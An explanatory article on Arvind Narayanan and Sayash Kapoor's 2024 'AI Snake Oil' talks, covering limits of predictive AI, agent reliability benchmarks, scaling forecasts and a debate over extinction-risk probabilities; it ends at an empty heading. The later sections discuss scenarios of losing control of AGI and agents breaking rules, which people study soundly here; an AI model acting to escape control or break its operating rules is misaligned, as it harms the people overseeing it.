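# Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI Snake Oil" Talks and Podcasts (2024)

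## What was the "AI Snake Oil" tour, and what did the authors set out to say?

*AI Snake Oil* is a book about artificial intelligence for general readers. Its authors are Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, who was then a doctoral student in the same department. Princeton University Press published it on 24 September 2024, and from July to December of that year the two explained its argument on podcasts, on public radio and in lecture rooms. In AI as Normal Technology's *FAQ about the book and our writing process*, a post of early October, they put the count so far at about 50 talks, interviews and podcasts. (*AI as Normal Technology* is the name their newsletter has had since 2025. During the tour it shared the book's title.)

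"Snake oil" is an old American name for fake medicine. Spike (2024), in *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*, printed an extract from the book's introduction, where the authors define AI snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised". They sometimes used weaker wording elsewhere. Narayanan said "probably can't" in Princeton Engineering's *'AI Snake Oil'*, an interview with both authors, and the newsletter has "perhaps cannot". The difference between "does not" and "cannot" matters for judging their claims, because engineers may one day fix a product that merely fails today, but not one that cannot work. The authors' boldest claims are that AI products for predicting people's futures cannot work.

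### From a talk about hiring to a book

Narayanan earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2009 and first worked on privacy, often checking whether companies did what they promised. By 2024 he directed Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where computer scientists work alongside lawyers and sociologists. According to Princeton Info's *Tech Meetup Event Separates AI Fact from Fiction*, Kapoor studied at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur and then helped build AI for content moderation at Facebook. *Time* magazine put both men on its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

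The project began with software that several companies were selling to personnel departments around 2019. It scored job candidates from a 30-second video, using body language and speech patterns. In WBUR's *The big promises — and hidden challenges — of AI* (2024), a public-radio interview, Narayanan recalled that he looked for evidence that this could work and found none. Princeton Info reports that a researcher at one hiring-automation firm had also approached him while the firm was hiding evidence that its tool worked less well than advertised. Narayanan criticized such products in a talk at MIT, calling them elaborate random number generators, and posted the slides online on 19 November 2019.

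Narayanan expected perhaps 20 colleagues to look at the slides from his talk. Instead, people downloaded them tens of thousands of times, and his tweets about them drew 2 million views, the authors write in AI as Normal Technology's *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*. Within two days he had 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or a book. In a 2024 lecture, according to Georgetown University's student newspaper The Hoya, he explained that he had said nothing profound, but many people already suspected that companies were overselling AI, and few critics who built AI themselves were saying so.

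Narayanan had already outlined the later argument in his slides, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, which sorted applications by the kind of task. Perception tasks, such as recognising a face or transcribing speech, have a right answer that a system can learn from examples, so progress was fast and real. Tasks that automate judgment, such as filtering spam or detecting hate speech, were improving but would never be perfect, because reasonable people disagree about the correct decision. He labelled predicting social outcomes, such as who will reoffend or do well in a job, "fundamentally dubious". He made what he called a falsifiable claim about this last group, that AI does not substantially beat a manual score built from a few facts about the person. He wrote that he would change his mind or add caveats if contrary evidence came to light.

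Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, is almost absent from the 2019 slides. The only example is deepfakes, loosely grouped under perception. When Narayanan returned to MIT in April 2025, he recalled telling the 2019 audience that generative AI was making rapid progress, according to the transcript by The Singju Post (2025). The slides only weakly support this. He was more precise in an interview with VentureBeat while the book was still in draft, saying that his early talks were almost entirely about predictive AI and that the speed with which chatbots became a consumer product surprised both him and Kapoor. He said they kept their arguments and rebalanced the book.

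About three years of research separated the slides from the book. Narayanan did not think he knew enough to write a book, so in 2020 he and the sociologist Matthew Salganik taught a course called Limits to Prediction, and Kapoor, who had just arrived, took it. The class read attempts to predict social outcomes and found strong limits in nearly all of them. The one exception was a set of papers in which political scientists reported that AI predicted civil wars far better than older statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor found errors in every paper that claimed this advantage. Once they corrected the errors, the AI methods did no better than 20-year-old ones.

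The authors started the newsletter and began writing the book in mid-2022, and handed in the final manuscript in January 2024, eight months before publication. They had tried to write only what would still be relevant in five years, but much of what interviewers asked about in the autumn of 2024 (software agents, OpenAI's new reasoning model o1, whether progress was slowing) was newer than the text. On those subjects the authors often drew on recent papers and newsletter posts.

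### One word for many technologies

AI as Normal Technology's *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online* outlines the book's eight chapters. After the introduction, two chapters cover how predictive AI goes wrong in practice and whether anyone could fix it. The fourth covers the seven-decade history of generative AI. Chapter five examines the claim that advanced AI might wipe out humanity, and chapter six covers why AI has not fixed social media. The last two are about the hype from companies, researchers and journalists, and the demand for AI snake oil from struggling institutions. The authors write that "broken AI is appealing to broken institutions". For example, software can give a personnel department with too many applications a shortlist even if it doesn't measure anything about the applicants.

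Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on their argument that "artificial intelligence" is too broad a term. In the introduction, they imagine a world where people have no words for car, bicycle or rocket, only "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. When they hear of a breakthrough in rocketry, they ask car dealers for the faster model. Similarly, a chatbot and a bank's program for scoring loan applicants both learn from data, but they differ in how they work, who uses them and how they fail. Progress in chatbots is therefore no evidence that the loan program has improved, but a vendor who calls both "AI" can use that progress to make the loan program seem more credible.

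The authors therefore judge each type of AI separately. They are broadly negative about predictive AI, which forecasts what a person will do or what will happen to them, to inform decisions about jobs, bail or medical care. They are positive about generative AI in the long run but critical of its chaotic release, which they compare to giving everyone in the world a free buzzsaw. *AI Scams Are the Point*, The New Republic's review of the book, explains that content-moderation AI covers both the systems that look for rule-breaking posts and those that personalise what each user sees. The authors think this technology often works but falls short of what is promised.

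An AI application can also do harm when it works well. At MIT in 2025, Narayanan drew the book's framework as a chart with two axes, one for how well an application works and one for how much harm it does. Software that scores personality from video interviews is harmful because it fails, while face recognition for mass surveillance is harmful partly because it has become so accurate. The book gives little space to tools that work and are harmless, such as autocomplete, because few people would read 300 pages praising them.

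Narayanan and Kapoor also use "predictive AI" somewhat loosely. In the FAQ, it means AI for decisions about people, but in the introduction it also includes forecasting which machine in a warehouse will break down next month. When WBUR's host asked for a good use of predictive AI, Narayanan chose a model from Flint, Michigan, that estimates which houses have lead pipes, so that the city can dig where it is most likely to find them. He gave good reasons: the model is much more accurate than those used in hiring or bail, it reconstructs a lost record of the past instead of guessing at the future, and it helps a city spend a limited budget on its residents. The unqualified claim that predictive AI does not work is defensible only for forecasts about individual people, and even there Narayanan made an exception for bank lending, where he thought imperfect prediction was the best option available.

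### Who was listening

The authors' topics depended a good deal on the interviewer. In *AI Snake Oil*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed both for Tech Policy Press, whose audience works on technology regulation, and spent much of the hour on content moderation. Narayanan told him about the famous photograph of a burned girl in the Vietnam War, which Facebook once removed. Many people, Narayanan included, assumed that a poor classifier had detected only the nudity. In fact, Facebook's policy staff had discussed the picture and put it in the training material for moderators. The hard part was deciding what the platform should allow, and Kapoor argued that people would have to keep making those decisions even as AI took over more of the detection.

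20VC's *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), an episode of a venture-capital podcast, was about scaling, which means improving models by increasing their size, their training data and the computing power behind them. Narayanan doubted that more computing power would keep producing equal gains. (The 20VC show notes call him "a big proponent of the AI scaling myths", which is the opposite of his position.) *Arvind Narayanan* (Schrepel, 2024), an episode of the podcast Scaling Theory, covered similar topics, as well as transparency and antitrust.

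The conversations with machine-learning researchers were more technical. TWIML AI's *AI Agents* (2024) covered agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. It also covered what Narayanan calls the capability–reliability gap, the difference between what an agent can do sometimes and what it does dependably. Lambert's *Interviewing Arvind Narayanan on making sense of AI hype* covered the same theme, along with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many people use that term for a single system that can do everything. Narayanan called the single system "a total red herring" and said he cared about the economic question of whether AI can automate a wide range of the work that people now pay for.

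Kapoor discussed catastrophic risk from AI in two interviews of his own. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably grave permanent loss, and a person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to it. Machine Learning Street Talk's *How seriously should we take AI X-risk?* (2024) covered how much weight governments should give such a speculative danger. In *AI Snake Oil*, an episode of the think tank TechFreedom's Tech Policy Podcast, he called precise p(doom) figures incoherent. The podcast directory Metacast dates that episode to the day before publication.

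The talks and podcasts for general audiences covered the book most broadly. In *AI Snake Oil*, for the podcast Nonzero, Wright (2024) and Narayanan discussed chatbots, courts, hospitals and social media. Narayanan lectured to alumni in Princeton University's *TigerSide Chat* (2024), and he and Kapoor both appeared at Princeton University's *CITP Book Discussion* (2024). Kapoor took questions from the computer scientist Tom Goldstein in George Washington University's *AI Snake Oil with Sayash Kapoor* (2024). At Georgetown, Narayanan gave the example of a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, who had promised to let a chatbot make the decisions. He said that politics is messy because it is where a society works out its deepest disagreements, so automating the mess away misses the point.

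| Date (2024) | Venue | Speaker | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Machine Learning Street Talk | Kapoor | Existential risk and governments |
| 28 August | 20VC | Narayanan | Computing power, data, future of models |
| 11 September (recorded) | Nonzero, with Wright | Narayanan | Generative and predictive AI, social media |
| September, before publication | Scaling Theory, with Schrepel | Narayanan | Scaling, AGI, policy |
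| 23 September | Tech Policy Podcast (TechFreedom) | Kapoor | p(doom), limits of prediction |
| 24 September | City Lights bookshop (online); WIRED | Narayanan (WIRED) | Book launch; AI hype |
| 29 September | Tech Policy Press, with Hendrix | Both | Content moderation, policy |
| 30 September | Princeton University alumni talk (online) | Narayanan | Overview of the book |
| 4 October (recorded) | Interconnects, with Lambert | Narayanan | AGI, agents, scaling |
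| 7 October | TWIML AI | Narayanan | Agents and their reliability |
| 10 October | Princeton University, policy centre | Both | Book discussion |
| 24 October | Princeton Public Library | Both | The book and current AI topics |
| 4 November | Georgetown University | Narayanan | Government, jobs, disinformation |
| 19 November | George Washington University | Kapoor | Types of AI, why organisations buy snake oil |
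| 27 November | WBUR, *On Point* | Narayanan | Hiring, bail, child welfare |
| *Later: 17 April 2025* | MIT, with the economist Daron Acemoglu | Narayanan | The book's framework, AI and work |

### Optimists with a gloomy title

Nearly everywhere they went, Narayanan and Kapoor had to explain that they were not against AI. Kapoor told Hendrix that both of them were optimistic about some uses, above all in knowledge work. One of the book's peer reviewers had objected to their taking any such stance. Kapoor considered the objection but kept the stance because he believed that ordinary people still had a say in how AI would develop. Narayanan, whose two children had each had their own iPad since the age of one or two, went further and called himself a techno-optimist, which he said had shocked some of his long-time Twitter followers.

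Narayanan also described himself as one of the heaviest users of generative AI he knew. He used it for code and data analysis, and at home for small throwaway programs. When his five-year-old daughter was learning to tell the time and he got bored of drawing clocks, he had Anthropic's chatbot Claude write a program that generated random clock faces. They played with it for ten minutes and never opened it again. Kapoor's optimism was more general. He spoke about what AI could do for knowledge workers and said little about his own habits.

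Narayanan and Kapoor hoped for a rather undramatic future. They argued that people call a technology AI while it is new and unreliable and stop once it works, as happened with spell check and robot vacuum cleaners. They expected the same to happen with self-driving cars, and Narayanan hoped that within a couple of decades automation would play a part in most car journeys and cut the roughly one million road deaths a year. They were optimistic about a slow process that needs critics, and that optimism fits the book better than its title suggests.

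Narayanan and Kapoor had once considered themselves part of the AI ethics community, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination, and had shared its view that talk of catastrophe was a distraction. By October 2024 they no longer identified with that community or held that view. They wrote in the FAQ that worry about safety had made policymakers pay more attention to civil rights, too.

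The book sold about 8,000 copies in its first days, and *Nature*, Bloomberg and *Forbes* put it on their lists for 2024. Reviewers mostly liked it. Quill's *A new book tackles AI hype* recommended it to policymakers and casual web users, and Shaastra's *Good AI, bad AI* described it as a serious book with a "clickbait title". Publishers Weekly called it a "solid overview of AI's defects", though Narayanan and Kapoor, who are optimists, would probably have described it differently.

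## Which AI did they say does not work, and which did they call overhyped?

Narayanan and Kapoor used the term "snake oil" mostly for predictive AI, and called generative AI useful but overhyped. But in CXOTalk's *AI Snake Oil Exposed*, an interview from early 2025, Narayanan said that software for detecting chatbot-written homework does not work either, as far as he had seen. He also described DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" and offered $1 million to any attorney who would wear an earpiece and let it argue a case in the US Supreme Court, where electronic devices are not allowed. He thought such deception was rare, and said that vendors more often exaggerate something that works a little, such as ordinary statistical regression.

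### Predicting one person's future

Predictive systems learn from records of other people. A hiring tool, for example, looks for traits that a company's successful employees share, then scores each applicant on how well they match. Narayanan and Kapoor think this usually fails, first of all because much of what shapes a person's life is never recorded.

Their main evidence was the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition led by Salganik, the sociologist who taught the Princeton course on prediction with Narayanan. Researchers had followed several thousand American children from birth to age 15 and collected about 13,000 variables on each family. The organisers gave 160 teams the data up to age nine and some of the results at 15, and asked them to predict the remaining results for six outcomes, including school grades and eviction. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a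 scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik and colleagues (2020) reported that the best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes, only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables.

Narayanan stressed on the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast that very different algorithms had made nearly the same predictions. He concluded that cleverer algorithms would not have helped, because the information was missing. When researchers interviewed some of the families, they heard about a kind of help that no data set will ever record. A kind neighbour had talked to a struggling child every day and brought blueberries, and the child did much better as a result.

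The experiment does not fully prove his point. The data covered fewer families than variables, and algorithms can also reach similar results because they all have too few examples to learn from. Narayanan accepted that much bigger data sets might allow better predictions, though he guessed the gains would be small. That guess is reasonable but weaker than the book's claim that such products cannot work.

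Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan (2023), collected the other objections in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures, and found that all seven of their objections applied to every one. One objection is that the data rarely come from the place where the system will be used. A model trained on one employer's staff may do badly at another firm, so a vendor's claim of "97% accuracy" is of little use to a buyer. Another is that people adapt. An applicant who learns that software scores facial expressions can practise them without getting any better at the job. The paper is an argument with case studies and does not measure how much each problem reduces accuracy.

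A good prediction can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose software finds that chess players do well as programmers. Narayanan pointed out that chess may not have made them better at programming; perhaps chess players at college have more friends who take computer science. An employer wants to know what will happen if it hires someone. That is a question about cause and effect, which the employer can't answer from a pattern in old data. He thought the same data might be more useful for studying the employer. The company might find, for example, that new staff do badly under one manager, and could fix that.

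### What a score of 70% means

COMPAS is a program that estimates risks for American judges, such as how likely a defendant is to commit another crime in the next couple of years. It uses the defendant's age, past offences and a questionnaire with 137 questions, including one about how often the person is bored. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it was biased because it labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, and many of the people with that label did not reoffend. Narayanan thought low accuracy was a more basic problem. He said that COMPAS and similar tools are less than 70% accurate, when random guessing would be 50% accurate.

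The figure he gave is a measure called AUC, which is only loosely "accuracy." An AUC of 70% means that if you pair each defendant who reoffended with each one who did not, the tool gives the reoffender the higher score in 70% of the pairs. It does not mean that the tool is right about 70 out of 100 defendants.

Suppose 40 of 100 defendants will reoffend. Pairing each of those 40 with each of the other 60 gives 2,400 pairs, and a tool with an AUC of 70% ranks 1,680 of them correctly. But a judge has to decide about individuals, so someone must choose a score above which a defendant counts as high-risk. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the best cut-off classifies about 66 of the 100 defendants correctly. Predicting that none of them will reoffend requires no data and is correct for 60.

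| Reoffenders among 100 defendants (assumed) | Right with the best cut-off at an AUC of 70% | Right when always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 | 50 |
| 40 | 66 | 60 |
| 30 | 72 | 70 |

So when one outcome is much more common, a tool like this adds very little, and Narayanan's comparison with a coin flip makes it look better than it is. It still has some value, because a judge who has to choose which ten defendants most need supervision is better off with a weak ranking than with the same guess about everyone. Narayanan answered that the only real information in the ranking is that people with past arrests are more likely to be arrested again, which judges could read in the file themselves. He made much the same claim in his 2019 slides.

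He also thought the acceptable error rate depends on what happens to the person. He did not object to tax authorities using AI to choose whom to audit, because an audit only annoys an honest taxpayer, and a fine comes only if the audit finds cheating. But a defendant who gets a wrong score may spend months in jail before trial.

### Why weak tools find buyers

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the demand by saying that "broken AI is appealing to broken institutions", which puts much of the blame on the buyers. Hiring software gives an overwhelmed employer a shortlist, but the relief is brief because applicants now use AI too and send out far more applications.

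Vendors promise savings from automation, but their fine print requires a person to make the final decision. In practice, Narayanan said, that person just approves whatever the software recommends. Carefully checking each case would eliminate most of the savings. For hiring, he preferred a partial lottery, in which the employer checks that applicants meet the basic requirements and then draws names at random. He argued that finer rankings are an illusion, since so much of a person's later performance depends on things nobody knows at the interview.

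Even a tool that predicts fairly well can do harm in a struggling institution. Some universities use software to identify students who may drop out, so that staff can help them. Narayanan described a college that used it at the start of the first semester to encourage those students to leave before they counted in its graduation statistics. More accurate predictions would only have made this easier for the college to do.

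Unlike other buyers, social media companies build some of the best AI themselves, so, as Kapoor told Hendrix, nobody is fooling them about what it can do. Their spam filters work well because the sites would be unusable without them. Narayanan and Kapoor both expected AI to take over detection work, including much of the distressing labour that tens of thousands of people now do, often in poorer countries. But more accurate software cannot settle what speech to allow, because people with different values disagree about it.

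The rules also need constant revision because users find ways around them. Kapoor mentioned communities that discuss eating disorders in slang once a platform bans the usual words. Narayanan thought platforms needed human moderators to notice such changes and to hear appeals from people who believe their posts were wrongly removed. He would want human appeals even if the automatic system were more accurate, because people who have lost something are entitled to a hearing. Job applicants are entitled to one too, so this part of his case against predictive AI would hold even if the technology improved greatly.

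### Passing an exam and doing a job

Generative AI could plainly do impressive things, but this led people to expect too much of it. When OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 passed the bar exam and the medical licensing exam, many people concluded that it would soon replace lawyers and doctors. Narayanan told Lambert that models were improving only in "a limited sense of better". Exam questions are fully specified and have answers that examiners can mark. He said that much of what professionals know is more like knowing how to ride a bicycle. They learn it by working in an organisation and with particular people, and nobody has written it down for a model to train on. He later called the idea of AI agents as drop-in replacements for workers "a little bit silly", because a job consists of dozens or even hundreds of small tasks.

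An agent that can do each of those tasks may not do them dependably, which is the capability–reliability gap. The authors' example is a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. It clearly has the capability, but no one would keep using it. Small differences in reliability matter more in long tasks. Lambert borrowed arithmetic from chip manufacturing, where a product may go through a thousand steps. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 37% of the products come out right, but at 99.99% about 90% do. He wondered whether bigger models were mostly getting better in this way, and Narayanan thought that made sense.

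*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on a tedious but useful part of research, which is running other scientists' code. Scientists often publish their code and data, but others often cannot get the code to run. The test has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. At the hardest level, an agent gets the code and a file of instructions. It has to install the right software, run everything and answer questions about the results, and it passes only if all its answers are correct.

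AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent running on GPT-4o, passed 6.7% of the hardest tasks. The researchers then spent a few days adapting it, adding a check that it had submitted its report in the right format and some hints, such as to work out which software packages it needed before running anything. Its score rose to 21.5% on the hardest tasks and from 35.6% to 60% on the easiest. Narayanan therefore thought that automation of economically valuable work would probably come through many such adaptations of general tools, each taking a few days, and would not require one system able to do everything unaided.

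Fifteen months later, Kapoor declared the benchmark solved. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the Princeton team's adapted agent software and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. The Claude Code score rose to 95% after the team corrected grading errors. The adapted software may have scored lower because its detailed instructions, which had helped GPT-4o, held a better model back. This weakens Narayanan's argument about adaptation, because nobody had to tailor Claude Code to CORE-Bench. The software around the model still mattered a great deal, though, since Claude Code is a carefully engineered product.

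The benchmark was also easier than real life. Its designers chose only papers whose results they could reproduce and whose code ran in under 45 minutes. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) lists this bias as a major limitation. Even so, in little more than a year, agents went from failing about four-fifths of the hardest tasks to passing nearly all of them.

### The forecast about bigger models

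On the podcast 20VC in August 2024, Narayanan predicted that there would be few further tenfold jumps in model size, "possibly zero". The main reason he gave was data, because companies were already training on nearly everything they could get. (The show notes have him denying that data is the bottleneck, which is not what he said.)

Narayanan and Kapoor had made a longer argument about scaling in June, in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. Research had shown that bigger models get steadily better at predicting the next word, as measured by perplexity. But users care about new abilities, and there is no law for predicting when those will appear. They estimated that transcribing all the speech on YouTube would produce less text than Meta had already used to train Llama 3. They also noted that the newest models were often cheaper than the ones they replaced, and probably smaller. They expected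 training to keep using more computing power and allowed that there might be "a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left", but they saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

For a few months this looked prescient. In November TIME described press reports that leading companies were getting diminishing returns from larger models. But in December, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was premature to declare scaling dead. They thought inference scaling, which means letting a model do more computation while it answers a question, could bring rapid gains in the short term, especially where answers are easy to check, as in coding and mathematics. They doubted that it would help much with writing or translation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more confident, writing in a comment quoted by Willison (2024) that scaling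 was continuing and that the curve might even have become steeper.

Narayanan's forecast was about model size, and it's hard to check because the leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their models. Size is also a poor guide to what models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated from prices that, already in June 2024, none of the three leading developers' best models was its biggest.

AI capability has grown much faster than their talks suggested, as the rise in CORE-Bench scores shows, and the plateau they thought possible in 2024 did not happen. People who study these trends full-time have underestimated them too. A researcher at METR, which rates software tasks by how long they would take a human expert, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her January 2026 forecasts seemed much too conservative a month later.

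The December 2024 essay said that "it remains to be seen" whether generating millions of tokens (pieces of text) on one real problem would help. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, using 2.6 billion tokens at a cost of $916. Kapoor and Narayanan criticised the announcement because the prompt was thousands of lines long and Google had released neither the code nor any analysis of whether the agents had copied it. They still counted the demonstration as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work alone for very long periods on some tasks.

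The essay also suggests that such long attempts should work best on formal proofs, because the software that checks them makes almost no mistakes. The authors had found that when a program keeps trying until a checker accepts its answer, a slightly faulty checker spoils the method, and performance can start to fall after about ten attempts. With a proof checker, the search can go on for much longer.

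### What agents still do badly

Most jobs have no perfect way to check an AI's work, and in those jobs Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts have held up better. Their most direct test of the capability–reliability gap is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which covered 15 models released over about two years. The tasks were airline customer service and general research with web browsing and files. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy rose a lot, but reliability improved only moderately in customer service and hardly at all in general research. Newer models estimated their chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules, but many still failed when the same request was reworded.

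Part of this result depends on how the researchers defined consistency. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², so an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If an old model fails a task five times out of five and a new one succeeds four times out of five, the score drops from 1 to 0.36, though any user would prefer the new model. The formula separates reliability from capability, as the researchers intended, but it can hide useful progress. The study includes no model released after mid-2026, so it cannot show whether later ones are more dependable.

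Unreliability matters less when someone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers adopted AI widely while it was still unreliable because they could review the code before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be a good assistant to a programmer, but a company that lets the same agent issue refunds on its own has to bear the cost of the agent's mistakes on the other 10%.

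## Why did they reject extinction forecasts as a guide to policy, and how did critics answer?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can predict how one child will do at school, and they trust predictions of human extinction even less. A year before their book came out, Matsakis (2023) asked them whether AI posed an existential risk, and published the interview as *The Princeton researchers calling out 'AI snake oil'*. Narayanan called the case for urgent action a "tower of fallacies". He thought people expected AGI soon because they extrapolated naively from the growth of models, and feared rogue AI because of purely theoretical examples. He also thought the remedies they proposed would concentrate power in a few AI companies, which would make every risk worse, including extinction.

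Kapoor added that funding had shaped the field. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had spent over $200 million on existential risk from AI in about five years, so many researchers worked on the subject because funders had selected them for their interest in it. That is a good reason not to treat the number of worried researchers as evidence, but they may still be right. As part of his evidence, Narayanan said in that interview that scaling had "basically stopped yielding dividends", but models have improved enormously since.

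Narayanan and Kapoor devoted a chapter of the book to existential risk, and by the time of the tour Narayanan was arguing the point more carefully. In Marketplace's *Not all AI is, well, AI* (2025), he said that thinking about large-scale risks was important and that he and Kapoor did some safety research themselves. He objected to the view that the danger is so imminent that governments should jointly slow AI down. "Where's the evidence?" he asked. "This is not how we usually do policy."

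Kapoor made the more technical argument, that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of extinction. He spent about 12 of his 50 minutes on it on Machine Learning Street Talk in July 2024, before moving on to scaling and agents. He returned to it in September on TechFreedom's Tech Policy Podcast, whose list of topics includes "p(doom): your guess is as good as anyone's". Both interviews drew on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay he and Narayanan had published in July.

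### Where a probability could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take the figure seriously without seeing their evidence. They think governments need such evidence even more than private forecasters do, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, especially when the burden falls unevenly. For example, if a government banned the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify, the people who lost access to them could fairly ask where the extinction probability came from.

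One way to estimate a probability is from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class, and choosing a different class might change the estimate by about 20%. For AI extinction, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

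In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) had made a serious attempt to estimate the risk using reference classes. Different classes, and different ways of combining them, gave starting estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction caused by AGI by 2070. He took this as a non-speculative reason for concern. The range is also good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because the top is more than 1,600 times the bottom and the estimate depends mostly on the choice of class.

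A probability can also come from a theory, as with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as size increases, so they can estimate how often a huge one should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if that assumption is right, the estimate doesn't cover whether people would lose control of AGI.

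The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor chose what they considered the best exercise in forecasting by judgement, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. In it, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) spent months trying to persuade one another. The table gives both groups' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

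| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons, they found ordinary speculation, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. They concluded that the numbers mostly measured how much each group worried.

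Liron Shapira, a podcaster who campaigns on the dangers of AI, devoted an episode of Doom Debates, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), to Kapoor's Machine Learning Street Talk interview. He accused Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses how strongly a person should believe something given the evidence, so a person can assign a probability without a reference class, even when there is little evidence.

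This objection partly misses their position, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They deny that a government may impose costs on the public because of a number nobody can justify. But the Bayesian view raises a difficulty for them, because a government that does nothing is also betting. Suppose a loss L has probability p, and a restriction costing C would reduce that probability by a share r. The restriction is worth its cost if p × r × L is greater than C. A government that weighs costs and benefits and still refuses the restriction is acting as if p were below C ÷ (r × L), even if it never states a number.

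Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, defended the forecasts on more practical grounds in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that politicians holding hearings on AI risk already assume the risk is big enough to matter, but rarely say how big. He argued that published forecasts give them something definite to disagree with, and compared the forecasts to central banks' surveys of expected inflation. He came close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view when he admitted that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that officials find an analyst's explanation easier to rely on than a number from a black box.

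Karger's follow-up study shows that the numbers can still be useful. It brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at about 25% and one that put it at 0.1%. The researchers looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer, but the best one they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. But when they asked about the next thousand years and included other disasters, such as AI killing half of humanity, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. So the sceptics mostly thought that disaster would take longer. The groups might never have discovered this if they had only called the risk "high" or "low".

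### Testing the forecasters

People often trust forecasters because their earlier forecasts came true, even without understanding their methods. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record doesn't justify trusting forecasts of extinction. Predicting elections well doesn't show that someone can predict alien landings, and a good record on common events can hide very bad estimates of rare ones.

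Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the second point with two imaginary forecasters. One reports the true probability of every event. The other does the same, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so their forecasts differ only slightly, and only for the rarest events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster was better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which measures squared error. They call such overestimates "simply empirically undetectable".

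That claim is too strong, because their calculation has the two forecasters answering different questions, so their luck is independent. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either scoring rule. If the organisers ask only about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 questions are enough. That project would be big but possible, though it still wouldn't show that skill at forecasting rare floods or bank failures carries over to superintelligence.

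Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer guessing too high than too low. In a footnote, they say there are also reasons the estimates might be too low, but they leave these out because the burden of proof is on the people who want restrictions.

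If they had to rely on anyone's forecasts, they would choose the superforecasters' over the AI experts'. That preference looks harder to defend in 2026. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that AI experts, including many safety advocates, have beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. But he is also wary of forecasts about unprecedented events. Two AI forecasting systems estimated the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, a cause his own movement is funding, at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that such systems aren't good at this kind of question, and he remained hopeful about a treaty.

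### What a government should do without a number

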